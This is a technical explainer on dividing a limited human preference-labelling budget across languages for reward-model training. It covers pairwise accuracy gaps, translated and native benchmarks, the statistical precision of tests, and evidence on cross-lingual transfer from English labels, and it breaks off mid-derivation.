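# Allocating Limited Preference-Annotation Budgets Across Many Languages

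## Reward models, preference labels and the budget problem

A preference-annotation budget is the money a developer can spend on having people judge which of two language model answers is better. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to train or rank the language model that people talk to. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

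Open collections of such judgments have been mostly English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier general-purpose datasets, only one of which includes any other language. Its own 40,476 comparisons, collected for NVIDIA, include 8,063 in 13 languages other than English. A developer who wants to serve speakers of those languages, and of many more, must decide how many new labels to buy in each. This decision is complicated because a reward model trained on English labels also gets better at scoring other languages. The improvement varies, and Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, could not predict its size from features of the languages.

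### From a comparison to a score

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label marking which is better. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, and the label is still useful because it shows which is less wrong. Developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

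A single preference label can require judgments from several annotators. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair on a six-step scale, then averaged the three judgments that agreed most. When the average was a tie, they excluded the pair from reward-model training.

To build the reward model, a developer takes a pretrained language model (the base model) and adds a small output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Annotators never say what that number should be. They say only which of two answers should get the larger one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

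P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the first answer scores 1 point more than the second, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

Training then adjusts the model so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. With y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label:

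loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the rejected answer leads by 1 point, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27 in magnitude). If the chosen answer leads by 3 points, the loss is only 0.05 and the gradient is close to zero. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes it very little, so two labels bought at the same price can differ greatly in value.

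The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair, so adding 5 points to the score of every Hindi answer leaves the loss on every Hindi pair unchanged.

### Accuracy, transfer and two kinds of label

Pairwise accuracy in a language l, written A_l, is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. The accuracy gap for that language is A_en − A_l, where A_en is pairwise accuracy in English, measured on matched test pairs with the same prompts and answers in both languages. Without matching, a harder test in Thai could be mistaken for a weaker reward model in Thai. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) made matched pairs by machine-translating an English benchmark into 23 languages and having people check the translations. Reward models of the scoring kind described above lost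 more than 8 points on average.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores in the same language, so adding a constant to every score in that language changes neither the loss nor pairwise accuracy. Such shifts occur in practice. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that reward models tend to score the same content higher in languages with less text on the web. One model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, yet a single threshold let through 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A higher A_l need not fix this problem for anyone who filters answers in all languages with one threshold.

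Cross-lingual transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training data in another. In-language data consists of training pairs written in the target language, whatever their origin. A native label is a preference judgment by a fluent speaker on text in that language. A translated label is the original label kept by a pair that was machine-translated from another language.

Translating preference data can remove the reason for a label. Wang and colleagues told their multilingual annotators to penalize replies in the wrong language, so an annotator might reject a reply for being in English when the user wrote in Korean. If the pair is then machine-translated into Vietnamese, both replies are in Vietnamese, and the rejected one no longer has the fault it was rejected for.

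### Why an error matters in its own language

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest score. If the reward model overrates stiff, formal Tamil, Tamil users will get answers written that way. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When this training goes too far, according to Lambert, the score usually keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls.

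A reward model's errors in one language mostly harm users of that language. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a simplified model with one prompt and showed that the direct effect of an answer on training is proportional to the probability that the model produces it. Wrong scores therefore hardly alter the result if the answers are improbable enough at the start. The paper did not study languages, but its result is easy to extend to them. A model that receives a question in Tamil will normally reply in Tamil, so its training is exposed to the reward model's errors in Tamil and rarely to those in English, and high accuracy in English does not directly protect Tamil speakers.

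However, Shang and colleagues also proved that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up training by keeping the model from getting stuck on it. An 8-point gap in accuracy therefore does not directly measure the harm to training.

In-language labels bring their own errors. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model from another language sometimes gave better results than one trained in the target language, and they suspect overfitting. For example, a Spanish reward model might overrate certain Spanish words because of an accident in its training data. A model that writes Spanish could learn to use those words, but a model that writes Turkish would almost never produce them. Their supporting evidence is thin. Word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language, and 63% when it scored text in other languages. Still, because overfitting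 is possible, we shouldn't assume that every in-language label helps.

### The budget problem in symbols

Number the languages l = 1, …, L. Let n_l be the number of new labels bought in language l, c_l the cost of one label there, and B the total budget. An allocation is the list n = (n_1, …, n_L), and the developer can afford it if

c_1 n_1 + c_2 n_2 + … + c_L n_L ≤ B

Write A_l(n) for the pairwise accuracy in language l after training on the purchased labels together with whatever data the developer already had. The whole list n stands inside the brackets, because labels in every language can affect accuracy in language l. The task is to choose n so as to maximize

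w_1 A_1(n) + w_2 A_2(n) + … + w_L A_L(n)

where the weight w_l expresses how much the developer cares about language l. No experiment can supply the weights. Someone who cares above all about the worst-served speakers would drop the sum and maximize the smallest A_l instead. In either case the useful quantity is the marginal gain, the improvement expected from the next label bought in a given language, which a developer must set against that label's cost.

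Lambert puts the cost of a piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, so $100,000 buys roughly 10,000 to 100,000 labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries, reports pay of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's country and education.

In *Budget-Xfer*, Idris, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) formulated a closely related problem for two other labelling tasks, finding names and judging sentiment in Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili text. They took one target language at a time, trained only on other languages, and counted the budget in sentences, so every label cost the same. Their experiments were also limited by the supply of labelled sentences, which the formula above leaves out. The strategy that allocated its whole budget to the single most similar language used only 57%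 of it on average, because that language ran out of labelled sentences. A developer buying preference labels can face the same limit where fluent annotators are scarce.

Solving the problem takes many training runs because each A_l depends on all the labels. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages that did not involve preference data, proposed estimating a curve for every pair of source and target languages to show how performance in the target rises with labels in the source. Each new label then goes to the source language with the highest marginal gain across all targets, counting both overall performance and equality between languages. For 20 languages, this means estimating 400 curves, and every point on a curve requires a training run.

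### Three decisions that get confused

Once n sets how many labels to buy in each language, a developer still has to choose which pairs to label. A developer can generate far more Swahili prompts and answers than anyone can afford to label. Pairs differ in value, so 1,000 well-chosen ones may be more useful than 1,000 random ones.

The mixing ratio, the share of training examples drawn from each language, is set separately from n. Without buying new pairs, a developer who owns 9,000 English pairs and 1,000 Swahili pairs can draw 10,000 training examples, half from each language. Each Swahili pair then appears five times on average, while nearly half of the English pairs go unused. Repeating pairs risks overfitting, which Lambert notes is why the most common practice is to show a reward model each pair only once.

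An experiment that varies the mixing ratio while holding the data fixed does not directly show which labels to buy. A developer can change the ratio later by paying for another training run, but cannot recover money spent on labels.

### Four simple policies

An elaborate allocation method has to beat rules a developer could apply in five minutes. In a made-up example, a developer has 10,000 labels, all at the same price, to divide among four languages. English, Chinese, Polish and Swahili have 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the users, and accuracy gaps of 0, 4, 6 and 10 points.

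| Policy | English | Chinese | Polish | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Shares by number of users | 6,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Most to the weakest (here in proportion to the gap) | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Buying only English labels makes sense if they are cheap and good, and if most of their benefit transfers to the other languages.

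Giving each language the same number of labels requires no information about users or accuracy. If a Swahili label cost twice as much as a Chinese one, Swahili would receive twice the money. The policy has some support from question answering, a different labelling task. *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems* (2021) compared ways of allocating 4,500 labels and found that splitting them evenly over eight languages gave higher and more even accuracy than putting them all into one language or dividing them among three.

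A developer who collects prompts from real traffic tends to get language shares that match the number of users. Wang and colleagues drew their multilingual prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and kept the proportions. Chinese made up 30.2% of the multilingual part and Indonesian 2.1%, or about 170 pairs. Such shares reflect the users of one particular service. *mR3* (2025) reports that 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, were 52% English, 10% Polish, 7% Russian and 5% Chinese, although Chinese has far more speakers worldwide than Polish. Allocating by number of users can also perpetuate poor performance, since people whose language a model handles badly have less reason to use it, and their language then gets fewer labels.

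Sending most labels to the weakest languages targets the largest gaps, but which languages are weakest depends on the base model. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which choose among fixed options and are not reward models. Relative to English, those built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points in Tamil and roughly 9 in Swahili, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0 in Tamil and 5.8 in Swahili. The same policy would therefore favor Tamil with Qwen3.8 and Swahili with Gemma 4. A large gap also does not guarantee a large gain from additional labels. In the paper's training runs, a few thousand examples in the target language narrowed large losses without closing them, and returns diminished beyond about 2,000 examples.

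## Measuring the accuracy gap in each language

A policy that favors weak languages depends on measuring each language's accuracy correctly. Suppose a developer sends most of the budget to Swahili because its measured accuracy gap is 10 points and the measured gap for Polish is 6. If the true gaps are 7 and 8, most of the budget has gone to the language with the smaller gap. A more sophisticated allocation formula would not fix this error if it used the same measurements.

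### An English benchmark in 23 languages

The usual test is M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench. RewardBench is an English collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Gureja and colleagues translated it with Google Translate and dropped prompts that make little sense outside English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon", and some programming tasks that translate badly. This left 2,869 pairs per language: 296 of ordinary chat, 407 of harder chat, 736 on safety and 1,430 on reasoning.

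In 2024, the gap depended heavily on the type of model. General language models that read both answers and name the better one lost about 3 points of accuracy outside English on average, and 6 at worst. Scoring models lost more than 8 points on average, and more than 13 at worst. The type of prompt mattered too. The ten best models lost 2.3 points on reasoning and about 6 on each of the other three categories, so a developer should expect a larger gap if users mostly want conversation than if they mostly want help with mathematics.

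The weakest language differed between reward models, as it did between decision models. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% in Spanish, 73.3% in Greek and 64.0% in Hebrew. Another built on Qwen 2 7B scored 70.3% in Hebrew and 60.5% in Greek.

Some of the measured gap came from poor translation of the test questions, which more preference labels would not fix. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker translation model, scores fell by 1 to 3 points.

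### Scores of newer models

Reward models have improved a great deal since the 2024 study, in which the best average was 83.5%, from GPT-4 Turbo. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested two newer models on M-RewardBench. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scoring reward model built on a multilingual base model and trained only on English preference data, to build training data. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general language model, to judge the results of the training. The table compares both with an 8-billion-parameter model from *mR3*, which writes out its reasoning before it picks an answer.

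| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | mR3-Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch | 91.3 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Italian | 91.0 | 91.3 | 90.0 |
| Spanish | 90.9 | 91.5 | 88.9 |
| Portuguese | 90.6 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| German | 90.2 | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| French | 90.2 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Average of all 23 languages | 88.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

The six languages in the table are all Western European, and the Skywork model is more accurate on them than on the other 17. It averages 90.7% on the six, which implies an average of about 87.3% on the rest. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same calculation gives closer averages of 91.3% and 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues give no English score for either model, so their figures show how accuracy varies between languages but not the gap from English.

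The 8-billion-parameter model in *mR3* scored 90.1% on the English RewardBench, 1.5 points above its average over the 23 translations. Persian was lowest at 86.6%, and 19 of the 23 translated scores were within a point of the average. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the English benchmark includes the pairs that Gureja and colleagues removed before translating. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model without the *mR3* training, scored 87.7% in English and 81.5% in Persian.

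Going by these scores alone, a developer who starts from a strong recent model has little reason to buy labels in most of the 23 languages. But M-RewardBench includes neither Swahili nor Tamil, and its labels come from English.

### What an English label can hide

A translated test pair keeps the label from its English original. If Indonesian speakers would reverse 10% of these labels, a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would score 90%, while one that copied English preferences would score 100%. Buying Indonesian labels could then make the reward model better for Indonesian users while lowering its measured accuracy.

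Gureja and colleagues showed preference pairs to native speakers, who agreed with the original label 84.1% of the time in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After the team filtered and corrected the data, agreement rose to 94.2%, 95.3% and 98.0%. Most of the disagreements concerned safety prompts on which an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels, so we can't tell from the higher figures how often a new group of speakers would agree.

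In a smaller check, team members who spoke Indonesian or Spanish also gave their own preferences on 50 randomly chosen pairs. The paper includes a few disagreements in Indonesian but no agreement rate. In one, the prompt asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. One answer declines to discuss it, and the other warns of serious complications and death. English speakers could easily disagree about that pair too, so the example is weak evidence of a difference between languages. A rate based on 50 pairs would have been imprecise anyway, with a standard error of about 4 points if the true agreement were 90%.

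The wording of a translated test is a separate problem. Both answers have passed through the same translator, so the test contains few of the differences in naturalness that a native speaker would notice between two answers written directly in Indonesian. Translated text also has a recognizable style, called translationese. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) tries to reduce the bias this causes in language models used as judges. It uses benchmarks chosen partly to separate translated text from native speakers' data, and its 8-billion-parameter judge set a record for open-weight models on M-RewardBench.

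### Tests that native speakers labelled

The obvious remedy is to have native speakers write the prompts and judge the answers. *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) did this for Indonesian, collecting 522 prompts from fluent speakers and five language model answers to each. Two groups of native speakers rated every answer for relevance and fluency and picked a favorite. Their judgments yielded 4,099 preference pairs, on which twelve models scored between 63.3% and 74.3%.

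*mR3* tested many of the same models on all three benchmarks, so readers can compare a translated test with a native one in the same language.

| Pairwise accuracy (%) | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (Indonesian) | IndoPref (native Indonesian) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7 | 84.6 | 68.9 |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | 90.1 | 87.9 | 72.8 |
| RM-R1-32B | 90.9 | 89.0 | 69.9 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.5 | 89.2 | 68.3 |

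A high score on translated pairs doesn't seem to guarantee a high score on native ones. On the translated test, the Nemotron model is almost as accurate in Indonesian as in English and beats Qwen3-4B by nearly 5 points. On the native test, it matches Qwen3-4B or falls slightly behind. M-Prometheus-14B, an older judge, averaged 77% on M-RewardBench but scored 48% on IndoPref, which is no better than guessing.

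The fall of 15 to 21 points can't be taken as the true accuracy gap for Indonesian, because IndoPref has no matching English pairs and its pairs may simply be harder. Difficulty alone can change accuracy greatly. M-RewardBench includes a small set of translations rated by human translators, divided into easy pairs (the best translation against the worst) and hard pairs (two with similar ratings). When judging translations from English into German, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95% on the easy pairs and 66% on the hard ones, a difference of 29 points with no change of language. Wiyono and colleagues do compare "English" with "Indonesian", but they change only the language of the instructions given to the judge. In that comparison, GPT-4.1 fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely moved.

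*MENLO* (2025), from Meta, covers far more languages, with 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties. Human annotators judged how close each answer came to the quality of a native speaker's writing. Language models used as judges without further training did worse than the annotators. Fine-tuning improved them substantially, but their judgments still differed from those of humans. Each variety has only about 137 pairs on average, too few to draw strong conclusions about any one of them.

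Comparing two native tests has another pitfall, because annotators make mistakes and may make more of them in one language. If a reward model is truly right on a share a of the pairs, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, it agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a reward model is right 85% of the time in both English and Swahili, but 5% of the English test labels and 15% of the Swahili ones are wrong, it will score 81.5% in English and 74.5% in Swahili. The developer will see a 7-point gap even though the model is equally accurate in both languages. The developer can partly correct for this by having a second native speaker judge the same pairs, then comparing how often that person and the reward model match the original labels. If the second speaker matches 76% of the Swahili labels and the reward model matches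 74.5%, there is little left to gain in Swahili, whatever the English score is.

### The same questions in human and machine translation

A developer who can't afford native prompts still has to decide whether people or a language model should translate the test. Du and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, though for their 25 decision models rather than for reward models. They gave the models the same questions in English, in the benchmark's own human translation, and in a new translation by a large language model. The questions came from XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, in ten languages other than English, and from Belebele, a reading comprehension test, in 13. Each of the 23 combinations of benchmark and language had up to 100 questions.

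The models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

| Average accuracy (%) | English | Human translation | LLM translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| Belebele | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |

The loss relative to English on XNLI was 10.0 points with human translations and 4.1 with machine translations. On Belebele in Tamil, it shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. In German, using human or machine translations made almost no difference on either benchmark.

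Du and colleagues think the likely reason is that a language model's translation stays close to the English and is easier for these models to understand than text a person wrote or translated. If so, a developer who tests on such translations will underestimate the gap, most of all in languages like Tamil where it is large. The order of the languages can also change. On XNLI, the weakest language was Vietnamese in the human translation and Swahili in the machine translation, although with so few questions this difference could be due to chance.

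The experiment used one machine translator and couldn't establish which version is closer to what real users write. A careless human translation would also lower accuracy and make the gap look too large. Machine translation can also lower scores, as the weaker translator did on M-RewardBench. It is safest to use the same translation method for every language compared, and to have native speakers write or at least rewrite the pairs in any language where a large purchase depends on the result.

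### How precise a test can be

All of these scores are estimates from a limited number of pairs. If a reward model's true accuracy is A and the n test pairs are independent, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

SE = √(A(1 − A) / n)

At 75% accuracy, a test of 500 pairs has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.019, or about 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 3.8 points either way, from about 71% to 79%. When a developer compares two languages using separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.7 points, and only differences above about 5.4 points are statistically significant. In the made-up example with gaps of 4 points for Chinese, 6 for Polish and 10 for Swahili, these tests could not reliably rank Chinese against Polish or Polish against Swahili.

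Matched pairs give a more precise estimate, because a pair that is hard in English tends to be hard in translation too. Let b be the share of pairs the reward model gets right only in English, and c the share it gets right only in the other language. The accuracy gap is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose accuracy is 80% in English and 75% in Polish, with 10% of pairs judged correctly only in English (b) and 5% only in Polish (c). With 500 matched pairs, the standard error of the 5-point gap is 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 if the two tests used unrelated pairs. The smaller error is a good reason to keep using matched tests despite their borrowed labels.

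Published error figures can understate the uncertainty in a score. *mR3* reports its 8-billion-parameter model's average on M-RewardBench as 88.44 ± 0.07, but the 0.07 covers only the variation across five runs on the same pairs, not how much the score would change with different pairs. Since *mR3* gives the four categories equal weight and the chat category has only 296 pairs, the standard error for a single language is about 0.7 points. The 4-point difference between Portuguese and Persian is probably real, but most of the ranking of the languages between them is noise.

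The number of pairs can also overstate a test's precision. IndoPref's 4,099 pairs would give a standard error of 0.7 points at 75% accuracy if they were independent. But they come from only 522 prompts, and pairs from the same prompt often have an answer in common. If the pairs from each prompt were either all judged correctly or all judged incorrectly, the standard error would be 1.9 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two. For a given number of labels, a developer building a test should therefore prefer many prompts with one pair each to a few prompts with many pairs.

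### How much of the budget to spend on testing

Test labels come out of the same budget as training labels, and the developer can't train on them without spoiling the test. The next table shows how much of a 10,000-label budget they would use if all labels cost the same.

| Test pairs per language | Standard error at 75% accuracy | Share of budget, 4 languages | Share of budget, 10 languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
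| 100 | 4.3 points | 4% | 10% |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 40% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | 80% | 200% |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so greater precision soon becomes unaffordable. With four languages, 500 test pairs in each is a reasonable compromise. This costs 20% of the budget, or 15% if the developer already has a good English test. With ten languages, the same precision would take half the budget, which is hard to justify when the test is meant to decide how to spend the rest.

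The share of the budget set aside for testing should depend on the budget's size, because the number of test pairs needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how many training labels the developer plans to buy. With a budget of 100,000 labels, 500 test pairs per language would use 0.5% of the budget for each language, and the developer could increase that to 2,000 pairs. With 1,000 labels, a decent test in two languages would use the whole budget. A developer with so few labels would do better to divide them equally among the languages and rely on public benchmarks to catch large failures.

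Testing in stages makes sense. A translated benchmark costs little and can reveal a 15-point loss, though a small gap on it doesn't rule out a larger one on native text. The developer can then buy native test labels only in languages where the result could change the allocation. If Swahili would get the largest share whether its gap was 8 points or 14, measuring the gap more precisely before dividing the annotation budget has little value.

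A test set must also be large enough to show whether the training labels worked, which can require more pairs than choosing the languages did. Suppose new labels raise accuracy by 2 points, correcting the reward model's choice on 6% of the test pairs and making it wrong on 4%. The formula for matched pairs applies again, with the old and new reward models in place of the two languages. With 500 test pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a real 2-point gain could easily be mistaken for chance. A measured gain of that size needs about 960 pairs to reach the usual threshold of significance, and detecting a real gain of that size reliably takes more.

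## What English preference data teaches about other languages

A 10-point accuracy gap in Swahili is not enough reason on its own to buy Swahili labels, because English labels might narrow the gap too and would help Polish and Chinese at the same time.

Suppose an English label adds one unit of accuracy in English and half a unit in every other language, while a Swahili label adds two units in Swahili and nothing elsewhere. Suppose also that English has 60% of the users, Swahili has 5%, and the developer weights languages by users. The English label is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the Swahili label is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. On these numbers, the developer should buy English labels first.

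The advantage shrinks as English data accumulates. If the developer already has so many English pairs that another one helps only a tenth as much, it is worth 0.08, and the Swahili label becomes the better purchase. In most transfer experiments, researchers train a reward model on a whole English dataset and then test it in another language. Good results are a reason to use public English data, but they don't show how much the next English label would add.

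### A reward model used outside its own language

Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a language model's output in another. Their main task was summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The labels were human ratings of single summaries as good or bad rather than preference pairs. Because people had rated summaries in all six languages, the study compares English labels with native ones.

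The team had a language model write 64 summaries of each text and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. PaLM-2-L, a large Google model, then judged whether this summary was better than an ordinary one from the same language model. The table shows how often PaLM-2-L judged it better (the win rate) and how accurately each reward model separated good summaries from bad.

| Language of the summaries | Accuracy, English-trained (%) | Accuracy, same-language (%) | Win rate, English-trained (%) | Win rate, same-language (%) |
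| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 62.2 | 71.0 | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| Spanish | 67.9 | 72.3 | 66.1 | 62.4 |
| Russian | 66.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| Turkish | 66.5 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Vietnamese | 70.8 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 58.0 |

In four of the five languages, a reward model trained on ratings in that language was more accurate than the English reward model, even though the English model had 14,031 ratings and the others had between 7,679 and 8,741. But the English model picked better summaries in all five. Ranking the six training languages by accuracy barely predicted their ranking by win rate (a rank correlation of 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement).

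The overfitting that Wu and colleagues suspect in same-language reward models could explain this, but the English advantage is less certain than the table suggests. When they used reinforcement learning instead of picking from 64 summaries, GPT-4 scored the English and same-language reward models within a point of each other in every language. Human judges rated only English and Spanish output. For Spanish summaries, the Spanish reward model had the higher win rate when the reward models picked from several candidates (69.0% to 67.4%), and the English one had the higher win rate after reinforcement learning (65.9% to 62.7%). With 100 to 250 examples per comparison, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

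A second task, open-ended dialogue, did use preference pairs. The English reward model ranked 68.4% of Spanish pairs correctly, and the Spanish one 67.8%. However, a rule based only on the length of the two answers scored 68.1%. The reward models agreed with that rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected by chance, so part of what transferred may have been a simple preference about length. They disagreed with the rule on the remaining pairs, so they had also learned something else. On Russian pairs, the English reward model scored 76.3% and the Russian one 64.4%, but the Russian model had only 2,627 training pairs, against 22,076 in English, and the test had only 135.

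Wu and colleagues also machine-translated the summarization ratings and trained a new reward model for each target language. Averaged over 30 language combinations, this gave a win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for using the original reward model directly. Translating English labels may therefore not be worth the effort.

### English labels against translated labels

The most direct comparison for reward models is in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024). Hong, Lee and colleagues combined five English preference datasets into 86,000 pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a reward model on each version from each of two 3-billion-parameter base models, and tested them on translations of RewardBench. The table shows the gain in pairwise accuracy, in percentage points, from training on the English version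 instead of the target-language version.

| Base model and test language | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.2, Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.2, Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.2, Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5, Spanish | +2.0 | −0.2 | +3.5 | +5.4 | +2.6 |
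| Qwen2.5, Italian | +6.1 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5, Korean | +2.3 | −1.6 | +4.5 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5, Chinese | −11.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +16.9 | +2.8 |

English-trained models scored higher on average in every language, but in Korean and Chinese most of their advantage came from reasoning. Without that category, their Korean advantage shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1.5, and in Chinese they fall 2 to 3 points behind. The reasoning test contains mathematics and code, which translation can easily garble, so translation errors may explain the result. Hong and colleagues instead interpret it as evidence that English training generalizes better across tasks.

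They don't explain the loss on Chinese chat. The loss is unlikely to be a fluke, since a larger Qwen model also lost 12.9 points there, and reward models trained on Spanish, Italian or Korean all beat the English one on the same test. A developer whose Chinese users mostly want conversation shouldn't rely on the average.

The bigger limitation is that only the English models were trained on original text. The others were trained on translated labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether 86,000 English labels are better than 86,000 native Korean ones. There are signs that the translated data was poor. On the Korean test, the Llama model trained on Korean scored 67.3%, below the models trained on Spanish (70.7%) and Italian (70.3%). On the Chinese test, the model trained on Chinese scored lowest of the five. Bad translation into Korean and Chinese would produce this pattern, but so would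 some harm from training in those languages, and the experiment can't separate the two. The tests were also translated from English, so anything that only native labels could teach would do little to raise a model's score.

The advantage also nearly disappeared in a larger model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, English training ranged from 0.9 points worse than target-language training to 1.1 points better. The model trained on Spanish had the highest average in Spanish, Italian and Chinese.

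Even where training on English preference data worked better, a large gap remained between English and other languages. The English-trained Llama model scored 90.0% in English, about 79% in Spanish and Italian, 71.6% in Korean and 70.2% in Chinese. Today's gaps are probably much smaller, judging by the English-trained Skywork model's results on M-RewardBench.

Hong and colleagues then used their reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The team trained Qwen on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favor the chosen answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. With GPT-4o as the judge, the English reward model led to better results than the target-language one in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied with it in Chinese.

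### Why English training can transfer

Inside a reward model, the base model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers h (the representation), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, r = v · h. Suppose that translating an answer into Korean shifts its representation by a fixed amount d. The score of every Korean answer then changes by v · d, which cancels when the model compares two of them:

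v · (h₁ + d) − v · (h₂ + d) = v · (h₁ − h₂)

In this idealized case, a reward model trained without Korean labels ranks Korean pairs exactly as it ranks the English originals. Real representations are messier, but transfer still requires the base model to represent the difference between a good answer and a bad one in roughly the same way in both languages.

Training on preferences also changes the base model, and Hong and colleagues argue that English training does the least damage. To measure this, they took a passage that exists in all five languages, recorded the final representation of each version, and stacked the five as the rows of a matrix. The singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ₅ of such a matrix describe how its content is spread over independent directions. The team calculated the share of the largest:

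f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The value of f is 1 if all five representations point in the same direction, and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. A rise in f after training means the model represents the five versions more similarly.

English training kept f closest to its value in the original model, while Korean training moved it furthest, toward 1. The changes were larger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama's target-language reward models were also less accurate. Hong and colleagues conclude that a reward model should preserve what the base model already knows about languages.

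This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across five training languages and two base models. English was also the only language without translation errors, so those errors could have caused both the larger changes and the lower accuracy in the other languages. Training on original Korean pairs would help settle the question. Representing languages more alike also may not be harmful, because another method does this on purpose and improves transfer.

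### Unlabelled text in the target language

That method is DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025) introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. It needs labelled English pairs and ordinary text in the target language, with no labels. The reward model gets a second output layer, the critic, whose job is to tell English representations from, say, Korean ones. Training alternates between three steps:

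1. The critic learns to give English and Korean text scores that are as far apart as possible. The difference between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move one set of representations to turn it into the other.
2. The base model changes its representations to reduce that distance.
3. The reward model learns from the English labels as usual.

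Wu and Choudhury support the method with an upper limit on the error in the target language:

target error ≤ English error + (K / 2) × W

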